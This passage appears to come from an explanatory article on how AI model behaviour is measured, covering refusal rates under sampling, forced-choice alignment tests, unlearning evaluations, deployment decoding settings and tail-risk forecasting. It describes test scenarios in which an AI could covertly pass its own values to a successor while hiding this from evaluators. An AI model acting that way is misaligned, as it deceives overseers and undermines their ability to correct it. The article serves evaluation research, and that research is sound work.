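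If every refused prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% would lose it at least once in ten. The observed shares are much lower, which suggests that the losses are concentrated in certain prompts, although the 8.1% also includes incoherent answers. Not every lost refusal was harmful. A model should answer about half of the full set of 2,650 prompts, so some of the greedy refusals were mistakes.

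### Choosing between two given answers

A base model's behavior as an assistant is harder to measure because the model may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Evaluators often avoid this problem by offering two answers and recording which one the model selects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues used this format to test whether training text about AI systems affects how a model behaves in the role of one. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI.

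Each of their 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned with the developers' wishes and one misaligned. In one question, an AI has to design its successor. It can make the successor adopt the developers' goals, or it can pass on its own values while hiding this from evaluators. The researchers also generated documents about AIs facing situations like those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. They generated none for the 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks. The base models selected the misaligned action at these rates:

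| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop on the textbook questions is the better evidence, because the added documents did not cover those situations. The difference also remained after post-training. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text selected the misaligned action for 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents on aligned AI.

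Every question appeared with the two actions in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The first model's 45% may therefore reflect hardly any preference between the actions, and it does not mean that the model would misbehave in almost half of such situations. A score of 9% requires a fairly consistent preference for the aligned action.

The meaning of such a score also depends on how the evaluator derives a choice from the model's probabilities. Suppose that on every question, a model gives the misaligned option's label a probability of 45% and the aligned option's label 55%. The misaligned rate is 45% if the evaluator samples a label, but 0% if the evaluator takes the more probable one. Under the second method, a drop in the misaligned label's probability from 51% to 49% on many questions could lower the score as much as a complete change of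 preference.

Some evaluators compare the probabilities of the full option texts instead, which tends to favor the shorter option unless they divide log-probability by length. Even then, the result depends on how the options are worded.

Even a perfectly measured preference between two texts reveals only the ratio of their probabilities. It does not reveal how much probability they have in total, or what happens to the rest. Take two hypothetical models that face the same question without any options:

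| Free answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| The aligned text from the test | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| The misaligned text from the test | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Empty answer | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All other aligned answers | 90% | 20% |
| All other misaligned answers | 9.4% | 79.4% |

Both models prefer the aligned text by 9 to 1, but a typical answer from X is aligned and a typical answer from Y is misaligned. The preference test also doesn't determine either model's mode. If one stock misaligned sentence accounts for 2% of Y's answers, and every other wording in either model stays below 0.1%, the mode of X is the empty answer and the mode of Y is the stock sentence.

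Listing the options also changes the prompt. A model may recognize the better of two actions when it sees both, but rarely come up with that action when the options aren't listed. Tice and colleagues define a model's alignment prior as the distribution of behaviors it draws from when it plays a given role. A choice between two texts is indirect evidence about that distribution. Post-training makes free-form answers less varied, which may bring the typical answer closer to the preferred option, but testing this requires free-form answers.

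Reisizadeh and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text answers to questions about hazardous biology, using a 7-billion-parameter model after two kinds of unlearning. With RMU, the two formats agreed. In both, drawing more samples at temperature 1 without truncation produced more leaks, while sampling with little randomness produced hardly any. With NPO, the multiple-choice score stayed at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which looked like successful forgetting. In free text, however, the model wrote gibberish, and when the researchers added a fifth multiple-choice option for not knowing the answer, the model picked it over 90% of the time. The four-option score was accurate, but it did not show that the model could no longer write a sensible answer on the topic.

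Scored choices take little compute, need no judge, and work on base models that rarely answer questions in a usable form. They work well for comparing models on identical questions, as Tice and colleagues did, but much less well for estimating how often a model would act in a certain way.

### The case for each way of measuring

Greedy decoding takes little compute and is mostly repeatable, so it is attractive for tracking a model from one version to the next. It can also be good enough for ranking. In almost all of the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, unlearning methods ranked in roughly the same order under greedy decoding and sampling. Its main weakness is that it gives one output per prompt and doesn't show how common that output is. In the earlier refusal example, the model complied 70% of the time when sampled but always refused under greedy decoding. Greedy rankings can fail too,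 as the reversal between Pythia and GPT-Neo shows.

Plain sampling estimates rates in the model's own distribution, independent of any product that uses the model. An evaluator can also reweight plain samples to estimate the rate under another temperature or a truncation rule, although the estimate becomes unreliable when the two distributions differ a lot. The main weakness of plain sampling is that long answers can become incoherent. Few products use plain sampling, so the measured rate may differ from the one users experience.

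People who want to know how a model will behave for users should test it with the settings users get, which may include more than a temperature. Howard and colleagues propose a system that begins every answer with greedy decoding. If the greedy answer turns out to be a refusal, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples a new answer at a high temperature. At temperature 2, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. Testing the underlying model with only greedy decoding or only sampling would not measure how this system behaves.

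A result measured under deployment settings no longer applies once those settings change. Hayes and colleagues note that people who reach a model through a programming interface can often choose the decoding rule themselves, and anyone who runs an open model certainly can. A model that leaks readily with p = 1 might leak almost nothing through a service that sets p = 0.2. Users can also ask repeatedly, so a rate per answer understates what a persistent user will see.

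### Forecasting harm too rare to appear in a test

None of these decoding rules helps much if a behavior is so rare that a test of practical size will probably miss it. To forecast such risks, Jones and colleagues estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the behavior, which can be above zero even when no sampled answer did. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to a much larger number of prompts.

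Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−ln(−ln pₙ) = A + B ln n

where A and B are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. In a hypothetical case with convenient numbers, the forecast looks like this:

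| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly miss the behavior, but a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces it in a tenth of its answers.

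The test of the method used 100,000 model-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

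The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Results were better with more data, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten with 900 test prompts and a forecast for 90,000.

This is the only one of the four approaches that addresses harm at the scale of a popular service, but it makes the strong assumption that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. People who want harmful answers may write prompts unlike any in the test. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unusual test set can change its slope.

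In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities from the probability of one specific harmful text, or of a keyword within it, because a single run of the network gives either one. They acknowledge that the probability of a specific text may not reflect how often a model gives useful instructions. That probability is only a lower bound on the rate, as with the exact and near-exact passages from *The Great Gatsby*.

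### What a report should state

For Llama 3.1 8B alone, Larsen gives flip rates of 5.1%, 23.6%, 27.3% and 32%, depending on the temperature, the number of runs and the judge. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot compare it with a figure from another study. Each way of measuring answers a different question and calls for different details:

| Measurement | Question it answers | Details to state |
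|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | What does the model return if it always takes the most probable next token? | Software and hardware, and whether repeated runs gave identical text |
| Plain sampling | How often does the behavior occur in the model's own distribution? | Samples per prompt, length limit, and how the evaluator counted derailed answers |
| Deployment settings | How often will users of this service meet the behavior? | Temperature, truncation and their order, system prompt, filters, and the date |
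| Tail forecast | How likely is the behavior over far more prompts than the test contained? | Origin of the prompts, number of points in the fit, and the method's past errors |
| Scored choice | Which of the given answers does the model prefer? | Whether the score compares labels or full texts, how it treats length and order, and whether it samples or takes the more probable option |

Whatever the method, readers also need the definition of the behavior and an estimate of the judge's error rate. If there is a control model, its score is just as important, as the retrained models in the unlearning tests showed. Rates for individual prompts are more useful than a single average, because an average compliance rate of 1% could mean that a model complies with each request 1% of the time or that it always complies with 1% of requests.

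A report of zero occurrences should include the number of samples, the decoding settings and an upper limit on the rate, for example "none in 1,000 plain samples for this prompt, so the rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence".
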